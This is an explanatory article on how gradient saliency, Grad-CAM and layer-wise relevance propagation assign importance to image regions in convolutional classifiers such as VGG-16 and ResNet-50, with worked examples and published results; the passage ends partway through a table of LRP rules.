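# Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation: how they weight features and why their maps can look alike

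## How an image classifier produces a class score

Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for finding which parts of an image mattered when a neural network classified it. Each produces a saliency map, which assigns every location in the image a number for its importance to the network's output. People use these maps mainly to check whether a model relies on the object or on its background. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, describe the case of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them.

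The three methods calculate feature weights differently, yet their maps can look much alike. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the numbers a network computes between the pixels and the class. All three methods start from one of those numbers, the class score, and work back from it.

### From pixels to a small grid

VGG-16 is a convenient example because its design is simple. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built it for a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The input is a colour image of 224×224 pixels with three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. The only preparation is to subtract the average colour of the training images from every pixel, so a value of zero represents average colour rather than black.

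The first layer is convolutional, which means it is a set of filters, each a small block of weights. In the first layer of VGG-16, each filter covers 3×3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights, plus a constant called the bias. At each position, the filter multiplies its weights by the 27 numbers beneath them, adds up the products and adds the bias. It then moves along by one pixel and repeats this with the same weights. The results form a grid called the filter's feature map, or channel, and each position in the grid is a cell. Cells have high values where the image matches the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain angle.

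The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, so it outputs 64 channels. Each filter in the next layer spans all 64 channels and so has 3×3×64 = 576 weights. Each filter in the last convolutional layer has 4,608 weights.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows every convolution. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, and its outputs are the layer's activations. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

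VGG-16 shrinks the grid with five max-pooling layers, each of which halves its height and width by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 square of cells in each channel. ResNet-50, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), shrinks the grid mostly by moving filters two cells at a time instead of pooling. It also has shortcut connections that add a block's input back to its output. Both networks add channels as the grid gets smaller. In their plain design, He and colleagues double the number of filters when the grid's height and width halve, to keep the amount of computation per layer the same.

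| Grid | Channels in VGG-16 | Channels in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 64 | none |
| 112×112 | 128 | 64 |
| 56×56 | 256 | 256 |
| 28×28 | 512 | 512 |
| 14×14 | 512 (last convolutional layer) | 1,024 |
| 7×7 | 512 (after the fifth pooling) | 2,048 (last convolutional layer) |

The last convolutional layer has 14×14 cells in VGG-16 and 7×7 in ResNet-50, though both layers hold 100,352 activations. Neighbouring cells are 16 image pixels apart in VGG-16 and 32 apart in ResNet-50. A saliency map made at this layer is equally coarse and must be enlarged to fit over the photograph.

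A cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 depends on far more of the image than its own 16×16 patch. The region of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field, which grows with every layer. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked 3×3 layers cover 5×5 positions and three cover 7×7. Pooling speeds up the growth because each pooling doubles the number of pixels that one step on the grid spans. By the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the receptive field is 196×196 pixels, which is most of the image. In ResNet-50 it is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the image's width.

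A high activation in the top left cell can therefore come from evidence outside the top left of the photograph. Position is still somewhat informative, because pixels near the middle of a receptive field are connected to the cell by many more paths than pixels at its edge. But the link between a cell and its part of the image is looser than a coloured patch over the image suggests.

### Two kinds of classification head

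The last part of the network, the classification head, turns the small grid into 1,000 class scores. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have quite different heads.

VGG-16's fifth max pooling leaves a 7×7 grid with 512 channels, which the network flattens into a list of 25,088 numbers. The list goes into a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, each with its own weight for every number in the list. This layer has about 103 million weights, roughly three quarters of the network's weights. A second fully connected layer of 4,096 units comes next, then a third with one output per class. A ReLU follows each of the first two layers.

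ResNet-50 uses global average pooling. It replaces each of the 2,048 channels by the mean of its 49 cells and feeds the 2,048 means into a single linear layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, the score for class $c$ is

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $w^c_k$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a bias.

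In this formula all 49 cells of a channel share one weight, so moving an activation from the top left cell to the bottom right doesn't change the score. In VGG-16, which flattens the cells instead of averaging them, the moved activation would be multiplied by a different set of 4,096 weights. The results then pass through ReLUs, so the effect of one cell also depends on the values in the other cells. Many algebraic results about saliency maps hold for the averaging head but not for VGG-16's flattening head.

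*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written with AI assistance, describes a toy experiment that gives some idea of what pooling over the grid does. Two small networks learned to tell plus signs from circles. All the training shapes were near the centre of the image, and all the test shapes were near the corners. The network with convolutions and a pooled head, which took the maximum of each channel rather than the mean, classified every test image correctly. The other network worked on the flattened pixels and classified 73.3% correctly. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the head, because the weaker network also had no convolutions.

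Both networks finish with a softmax, which turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The class score, also called the logit, is a class's number before the softmax. It is usually better to explain this score than the probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise only because the score for "cat" has dropped.

### The derivative and the backward pass

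The derivative of a class score with respect to a value is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes a little. If the derivative is 2, raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. The value can be one colour channel of one pixel or an activation anywhere inside the network.

The forward pass computes the score from the image. The backward pass then computes the derivatives of the score with respect to all the input numbers in a single run. Estimating them by changing each input number slightly and running the network again would take 150,528 extra runs per image for VGG-16. The backward pass starts with the number 1 at the score and moves towards the image. At a weighted sum, it multiplies by the weight. At a ReLU, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues explain, it multiplies by 1 where the forward pass had a positive value and by 0 where it had a negative one.

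At a 2×2 max pooling step, the largest cell in each block receives the whole derivative and the other three receive none. In VGG-16, each channel of the last convolutional layer has 196 cells and is followed directly by such a step, so at most 49 of those cells can have a nonzero derivative.

Usually many routes lead from a pixel to the score, and the derivative adds them up. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a sum over paths, where each path supplies the product of all the weights and all the ReLU derivatives along it. A very small network is enough to see this at work. Let the inputs be *a* and *b*, with two hidden units:

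$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad y = 3h_1 + h_2$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the first unit is −1 before its ReLU, which sets it to 0, and the second is 4. The score is 4. The path from *a* through the first unit contributes 2 × 0 × 3 = 0 to the derivative of the score with respect to *a*, because that unit's ReLU is off. The path through the second unit contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the derivative is 1.

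If *a* increases to 2, the first unit switches on and its path adds 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 to the derivative, which rises to 7 even though the weights haven't changed. A derivative describes only how the network responds to small changes around one particular input. A slightly different image can switch some of the ReLUs on or off and give a different derivative.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel or an activation measures the score's sensitivity to that value, which is how much the score would change if the value changed slightly. Sensitivity differs from contribution, which is how much of the score the value supplied.

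If *a* = 0 and *b* = 5, the score *y* = 3*a* + *b* is 5. Its derivative is 3 with respect to *a* and 1 with respect to *b*, so it is three times as sensitive to *a* as to *b*. But *a* contributes 3 × 0 = 0 to the score, and *b* contributes all 5. A correct map of sensitivities would therefore be brightest at *a*, where a correct map of contributions would be blank.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity is used to address the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", and contribution the question "what makes this image a car?" A sensitivity map marks the pixels one would change to make the image look more or less like the class, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also explains. Those pixels need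 not lie on a car, so a patch of hedge could be highlighted if a wheel there would have raised the car score.

Sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out for geoscience models. In a linear model without a bias, the contributions add up to the score (0 + 5 in the example above), but the derivatives don't add up to any particular quantity. Montavon and colleagues note that, for networks in general, the squared derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that image, not how high the score is.

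An input can have a small derivative and still contribute most of the output. Ancona and colleagues consider a model in which capital after ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second investment has a much larger derivative, but if someone put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, 1,050 of their final 1,150 dollars would come from the first.

The literature uses "local" and "global" inconsistently for this distinction. Ancona and colleagues call the derivative a "local" attribution and the effect of a feature measured from a baseline a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the terms for linear models. It calls the coefficient alone the global attribution, because the coefficient is the same for every input, and the coefficient times the input the local one. Both usages make sense but are easy to confuse,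 and the terms "sensitivity" and "contribution" avoid the problem.

In a linear model, a value's contribution is the output's derivative with respect to that value, times the value itself. This rule can fail for nonlinear functions. For sin(*a*) + cos(*b*) with both inputs at zero, the output is 1 and all of it comes from the cosine term. But *b* and the derivative with respect to *b* are both zero, so the rule gives *b* a contribution of zero. There is no one obvious way to divide up a nonlinear function's output, so different methods can give different results without any arithmetic errors.

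A feature's contribution also depends on a reference point. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes the contribution in a linear model as the sensitivity multiplied by the distance between the feature's value and the reference point. In *y* = 3*a* + *b*, when *a* is 0, changing its reference from 0 to −1 raises its contribution from 0 to 3 without changing the model or the input. The usual reference for images is zero, which in VGG-16 represents the average colour of the training photographs. Multiplying each pixel's derivative by its value therefore gives a contribution of zero to a patch of exactly that colour, even if the patch is part of the animal in the picture.

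## Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM: two uses of the same derivatives

A backward pass to the pixels computes derivatives at the last convolutional layer along the way. Gradient saliency displays the size of the derivatives at the pixels. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, averages the derivatives there and multiplies the averages by that layer's activations.

### Gradient saliency

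Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, and the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A convolutional network isn't linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

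$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c(I)$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ is its gradient, the list of the score's derivatives with respect to each input number. Each derivative takes the place of a weight in the linear model.

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, while a map needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the three:

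$$M_{ij} = \max_{q \in \{R,G,B\}} \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijq}}\right|$$

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 therefore gets the value 0.7. The absolute value removes the direction of the effect, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were greener looks the same as one that would lower it. Taking the maximum also ignores the other two derivatives.

The authors interpret the bright pixels as those that need the least change to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, as the patch of hedge in the car example shows. They made each published picture by averaging the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, so it is probably smoother than a map from a single backward pass.

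Simonyan and colleagues also entered the method in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet contest, which requires a box around the object as well as its class. They marked the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as likely object and the dimmest 30% as likely background, and a segmentation algorithm then extended the two areas by colour. They added the colour step because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The contest's winner failed on 29.9%, but its training data included object locations, while their network was trained only on image labels.

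### Why the map looks scattered

Gradient saliency maps tend to look like scattered bright specks. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compare them to white noise. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* computes maps for a bowl of ramen and an octopus, and compares both to the afterimages from looking into the sun.

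Part of the reason is that ReLUs block many of the derivatives in the backward pass. In an example from the chapter, four units have the values 1, 0, −1 and −10 before their ReLUs, and the derivatives arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the first unit is positive, so its derivative of 0.4 passes through and the other three become zero, including the largest, 1.1.

Max pooling also blocks derivatives, so a pixel's derivative is the sum over only some of its paths to the score. Each filter also applies different weights to neighbouring pixels. For instance, a filter that detects vertical edges has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so it can pass derivatives of opposite sign to pixels two columns apart. The sums can therefore differ greatly from one pixel to the next, even where the photograph hardly changes.

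Draelos and Carin attribute the white-noise look to "shattered gradients", derivatives in deep networks that vary almost unpredictably between nearby inputs. *Saliency Maps* points out that training doesn't discourage this, because it optimizes for correct classification whether or not the derivatives are smooth. Each derivative is correct for the exact image, so the scatter isn't a calculation error.

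SmoothGrad reduces the scatter by adding random noise to the image, computing a map, repeating this about 50 times and averaging the maps. The chapter's SmoothGrad maps are much easier to read than its plain ones. But they describe the network's average response to noisy copies of the photograph, which isn't quite the same as its response to the photograph itself.

ReLUs can also hide an important input completely. Take the score

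$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

With both inputs at 0, the score is 0. With both at 1, the score is 1, but the ReLU is off and both derivatives are zero. Gradient saliency would therefore assign zero to *a* and *b*, although the score would be 0 without them. *Saliency Maps* describes this problem as saturation, meaning that the evidence is already more than sufficient, so a little more or less of it doesn't change the score.

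### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value it refers to. For an input $x_i$ and a score $y$, the result is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

This applies the rule for contributions in a linear model to a whole network. Because the network is nonlinear, the product only estimates each value's contribution.

The multiplication gives more weight to pixels far from the average colour and darkens those close to it. It also makes the sign meaningful, since a positive product suggests that the pixel's value raised the score relative to a value of zero. Because the products are all in units of the score, one can add the products for a pixel's three colour channels instead of choosing the largest.

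Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by its pixel value, so the photograph's outlines also appear in the map. The map can therefore look more like the object than a gradient saliency map does, even though both use the same derivatives. It is still scattered, because the derivatives change sharply from pixel to pixel.

Gradient × input also works inside the network, with activations in place of pixel values. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so each product takes its sign from the derivative.

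### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which makes a map without computing derivatives but requires a network with an averaging head, like ResNet-50's.

Such a network averages before it takes the weighted sum of the channels. Taking the weighted sum at each cell first, and averaging afterwards, gives the same score. The intermediate result is the class activation map:

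$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The mean of this map over its cells is the class score, apart from the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. CAM therefore divides the score exactly among the cells of the last convolutional layer, not among the pixels. Enlarging the map to the size of the image only places each cell's share over the matching part of the image.

The feature maps $A^k$ are the same for every class, and only the weights differ. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

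VGG-16 doesn't have the required head, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt it. They removed everything after the last convolutional layer, added another convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, an averaging step and a linear layer, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. Its classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error of AlexNet, an older network, rose more after the same changes, from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two extra convolutional layers reversed most of the increase.

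The size of the grid also mattered. The original GoogLeNet already ends in global average pooling over a 7×7 grid. Removing some of its layers left a 14×14 grid and made it worse at classification, but its localisation error fell from 60.1% to 56.4%.

### Grad-CAM in steps

Rebuilding and retraining a network to explain it has an obvious drawback, which is that the explanation is then about a different network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for it by calculating the channel weights from derivatives instead of reading them off a linear layer. The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. For class $c$, it works as follows:

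1. Run the image through the network and record the class score $y_c$ and the activations $A^k_{ij}$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run the backward pass from $y_c$ to that layer, which gives a derivative $\partial y_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell in every channel.
3. Average the derivatives of each channel over its $Z$ cells to get the channel weight:
$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$
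4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight, add up the results cell by cell, and set negative sums to zero:
$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$
5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, and rescale its values to between 0 and 1 for display.

In VGG-16, step 3 reduces 100,352 derivatives to 512 weights, and step 4 produces a map of 196 numbers. In ResNet-50, the same steps produce 2,048 weights and a map of 49 numbers.

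If the network has an averaging head, the derivative at every cell of channel $k$ is $w^c_k/Z$. The average over cells is therefore also $w^c_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM produces the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero by the ReLU. Rescaling the map removes the factor of $1/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore describe Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM. They also apply it to image captions and to answers to questions about images, because the same steps work for any output with a derivative.

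Grad-CAM is closer to gradient × input than to gradient saliency, because it multiplies an averaged derivative by an activation. A cell where every channel has an activation of zero is therefore always dark.

*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations depart from the published Grad-CAM formula by including only the positive derivatives in the average, but still use the name Grad-CAM. Two maps labelled Grad-CAM can therefore have different channel weights even when the image and network are the same.

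### What averaging discards

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, which is justified only if the channel has the same importance everywhere in the image. This is true when the network's head averages each channel over positions, but not for VGG-16, whose head flattens the feature maps.

If a channel raises the score on the left side of the grid and lowers it on the right, its derivatives can average to zero, which removes the whole channel from the map. More generally, Draelos and Carin point out that after averaging, each channel's part of the map must have the same pattern as its feature map, with the signs reversed if the weight is negative. Averaging discards any information in the derivatives about which cells should count more than others or have the opposite sign.

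VGG-16's last pooling step leaves at least 147 of a channel's 196 derivatives at zero, but Grad-CAM multiplies all 196 activations by their average derivative. A cell whose activation was only the second largest in its 2×2 pooling square can therefore be bright in the map, even though setting that activation to zero wouldn't have changed the score.

Draelos and Carin think the averaging step probably came from the global average pooling in CAM. Averaging many scattered derivatives also gives a steadier weight than using any one of them. Selvaraju and colleagues tried weighting each channel by its largest derivative instead, and suggested that a maximum is less robust to noise. However, the localisation error was only slightly higher with the maximum (59.96%) than with the average (59.65%).

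Taking the absolute value of each derivative before averaging lowered the error to 58.19%. The authors still kept the signs because they thought the maps looked slightly worse without them. They also noted that most ImageNet images contain objects of only one class, so the test hardly measures whether a map can tell classes apart.

### What the ReLU hides

A negative weighted sum at a cell means that the channels active there have mostly negative weights for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues set these sums to zero because they wanted to show only the evidence for the class and expected negative cells to belong mostly to other objects. Leaving out this step raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%, by far the largest effect among their changes to Grad-CAM's own formula.

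As a result, a dark cell may have no bearing on the class or may be strong evidence against it. Because the ReLU comes after the sum over channels, a cell with a lot of evidence both for and against the class can also be as dark as a cell with none.

Selvaraju and colleagues also map the regions that count against the class, which the standard Grad-CAM map leaves out. They do this by reversing the sign of the derivatives and otherwise following the same steps. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the reversed map for "cat" should highlight the dog. Removing the dog should make the network more confident that the picture shows a cat.

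### Why the last convolutional layer

The formula works at any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one as a compromise because its channels respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and it still has a spatial grid, which the fully connected layers after it lack. When they applied Grad-CAM to earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 for the class "tiger cat", the highlighted area matched the cat less well the earlier the layer was. They judged the match by eye from example pictures.

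Using one weight per channel helps to explain the result. A channel late in the network may respond mainly to cat ears, so a high weight for "cat" makes sense wherever the channel is active. An early channel may respond to every diagonal edge in the photograph, whether it belongs to the cat, the carpet or a bookshelf. A single weight scales the channel's response to all these edges by the same factor, so it cannot highlight the cat's edges alone.

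### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet's 2015 validation images with an unmodified VGG-16. They kept the cells or pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. An answer counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right, so misclassifying more images also raises the localisation error. To separate the two kinds of error, the last column below gives the share of correctly classified images whose box was also right, calculated from the two columns before it.

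| Method | Network | Localisation error | Classification error | Correct boxes among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | VGG-16 | 61.12% | 30.38% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.51% | 30.38% | 62% |
| CAM | rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20% | 33.40% | 64% |

Grad-CAM clearly did better than gradient saliency, but the comparison isn't only between maps because the gradient saliency boxes also relied on colour segmentation. Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM came from the classifier, since CAM's boxes were slightly more accurate when the class was right. With five guesses per image, CAM had the lower overall error, at 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

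An accurate bounding box doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the network. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by their tracks. A faithful map would highlight the tracks and so score badly on a test that rewards highlighting the train.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared their maps with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak, so Grad-CAM's ranking of the parts of an image was only loosely related to the effect of covering them.

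The two studies with human participants in the Grad-CAM paper used Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation passes a derivative back through a ReLU only if the forward value was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the derivative itself to be positive, and it applies this rule at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels. In the product, the Grad-CAM map selects a region and the guided backpropagation map supplies fine detail, such as the stripes of a cat.

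In the first study, 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looked at maps of photographs that contained objects of exactly two classes, and had to decide which class each map was for. The study used 90 image-class pairs, with four kinds of map for each pair and nine ratings per image. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would have been right about half the time if they could choose only between the two classes. The guided backpropagation maps evidently carried almost no information about the class, while the Guided Grad-CAM maps carried some.

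The second study tested whether maps help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet on the dataset, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so that workers could not judge the networks by their predictions. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked them to rate the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present without Grad-CAM. Neither study tested Grad-CAM maps on their own.

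Selvaraju and colleagues also ran a smaller demonstration that is closer to how people use these maps in practice. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

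Both methods have since become reference points for newer ones. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) include gradient saliency among their baselines in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. They say that gradient and activation maps take little compute but object that such maps don't directly measure how the output changes when part of the image changes. Their own method masks regions and reruns the network, which takes many forward passes per image.

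### HiResCAM and LayerCAM

Most methods in the CAM family add up weighted feature maps and differ only in how they choose the weights, as *Poly-CAM* (2022) points out. HiResCAM and LayerCAM depart from Grad-CAM by giving every cell a weight of its own. With $g^k_{ij}$ for the derivative $\partial y_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, the differences are easy to see:

| Method | Weight of the activation $A^k_{ij}$ |
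|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | the mean of $g^k_{ij}$ over all cells of channel $k$ |
| HiResCAM | $g^k_{ij}$ |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$ |

Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging step. It computes gradient × input at the last convolutional layer and sums the result over the channels. If a network flattens its last grid into a single linear layer, the derivatives are that layer's weights, and the map's cells add up exactly to the score minus the bias. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its grid, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

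LayerCAM also uses the derivative at each cell but replaces negative derivatives with zero, as *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) explains. This removes evidence against the class from each channel before the sum, so that evidence can't cancel out evidence for the class in another channel. The method can also be used at early layers, which have finer grids, because an edge on the cat and an edge on the carpet can have different weights. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues combine maps from several layers to get both rough location and fine detail.

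### One derivative per pixel, one weight per channel

Gradient saliency gets all its spatial detail from the derivatives. The photograph affects the map only by determining which ReLUs are on and which cells have the largest values at the pooling steps. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives, which removes all their spatial detail, so the detail in its map comes from the feature maps.

The feature maps don't depend on the class. In VGG-16, the Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" combine the same 512 feature maps with different weights. The feature maps are also much smoother than pixel-level derivatives, because each has only 14×14 cells with large, overlapping receptive fields. Grad-CAM can highlight a cell only if a channel with a positive weight is active there, whereas gradient saliency can highlight any pixel the score is sensitive to, even one whose value is zero.

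## Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score instead of its derivatives. It divides the score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the next layer down, and so on towards the pixels. A neuron's share of the score is called its relevance. Here, a neuron means one unit of a fully connected layer or one cell of one channel.

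Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) to measure contribution rather than sensitivity. They objected to derivatives because a function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there.

### The basic rule

Suppose neuron *i* in the lower layer has activation $a_i$, and the weight $w_{ij}$ connects it to neuron *j* in the layer above. Its contribution to neuron *j* is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. The sum of all the contributions to neuron *j*, plus its bias, is $z_j$. If neuron *j* has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule is

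$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

The fraction is the share of neuron *j*'s value that came from neuron *i*. The sum runs over all the neurons that *i* feeds into, because each passes some relevance back to *i*. This rule is now usually called LRP-0.

If a neuron without a bias has two inputs that contribute 6 and −2, its value is 4. If its relevance is also 4, the first input gets 6/4 × 4 = 6 and the second gets −2/4 × 4 = −2. The two shares add up to the neuron's relevance of 4, and the input that lowered the neuron's value has negative relevance.

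LRP needs no special rule for a ReLU, because a neuron has the same relevance before and after it. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it gets no relevance from that layer.

The small network from the first section shows how this works over two layers. Its hidden units were ReLU(2*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*a* + *b*), and its score was three times the first unit plus the second. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the units have the values 1 and 5 and the score is 8, so their relevances are 3 and 5. The first unit's value of 1 is the sum of 4 from *a* and −3 from *b*, so its relevance of 3 is divided into 12 for *a* and −9 for *b*. The second unit passes 2 to *a* and 3 to *b*. The totals are 14 for *a* and −6 for *b*, which add up to the score of 8. Gradient × input necessarily gives the same two numbers here.

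For an image classifier, the starting relevance is the score of the class being explained, with all other classes set to zero. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to recordings of how people walk, removes the softmax first, so LRP divides the logit rather than the probability.

### Conservation, and how biases break it

Conservation means that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total, the class score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

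Conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions. For contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 4, this rule would give 3 and 1. The total is right, but the second input appears to support the class when it counted against it.

LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly only if there are no biases. With a bias of $b_j$, the shares that neuron *j* passes back add up to

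$$R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

If the contributions are 6 and −2 and the bias is 1, the neuron's value is 5. If its relevance is also 5, the inputs still get 6 and −2, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. With a bias of −1, the neuron's value and relevance are both 3, but the inputs still get a total of 4, so the total relevance increases as it is passed back to them.

Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's relevance over the inputs if necessary. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write the rule without the bias in the denominator. In the example with a bias of 1, the inputs would then get 7.5 and −2.5. This conserves the total of 5, but it attributes the bias's contribution to the inputs, even though the bias is the same for every image.

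### Small denominators

LRP-0 divides by $z_j$, which can be close to zero even when the contributions are large. For example, if two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the neuron's value is only 0.1. If its relevance is 1, which is possible when the neurons above give it a lot of weight, the first input gets 50 and the second −49. These still add up to 1, so relevance is conserved, but they would dominate the map even though the neuron was barely active.

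LRP-ε adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, keeping its sign. With ε = 0.1, the denominator doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the shares fall to 25 and −24.5. They now sum to 0.5, so ε has absorbed half of the relevance. The shares for the neuron with contributions of 6 and −2 hardly change, because its denominator only goes from 4 to 4.1.

LRP-ε therefore passes less relevance back through neurons whose inputs are weak or nearly cancel out. It shrinks all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, so the balance between its positive and negative evidence doesn't change. Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε would absorb all the relevance.

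### Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

Large shares of opposite sign arise only because positive and negative contributions cancel in the denominator. The other common rules limit this by treating the two kinds of contribution differently.

LRP-γ multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ before dividing. A neuron with an active ReLU has a positive sum, so this always makes the denominator larger. Negative contributions still get negative relevance, but less of it.

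The z+ rule ignores negative contributions completely and divides the relevance among the positive ones. LRP-γ approaches this rule as γ grows.

The αβ rule divides the relevance twice, once among the positive contributions and once among the negative ones. It multiplies the first set of shares by α and the second by β, then adds the two sets together. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1, which preserves the total relevance apart from biases. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule.

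The table applies these rules to the same two neurons, without biases. A superscript plus keeps only positive contributions, and a superscript minus keeps only negative ones.

| Rule | Fraction of $R_j$ that input *i* gets | Contributions 6 and −2, relevance 4 | Contributions 5 and −4.9, relevance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $z_{ij}/z_j$ | 6 and −2 | 50 and −49 |
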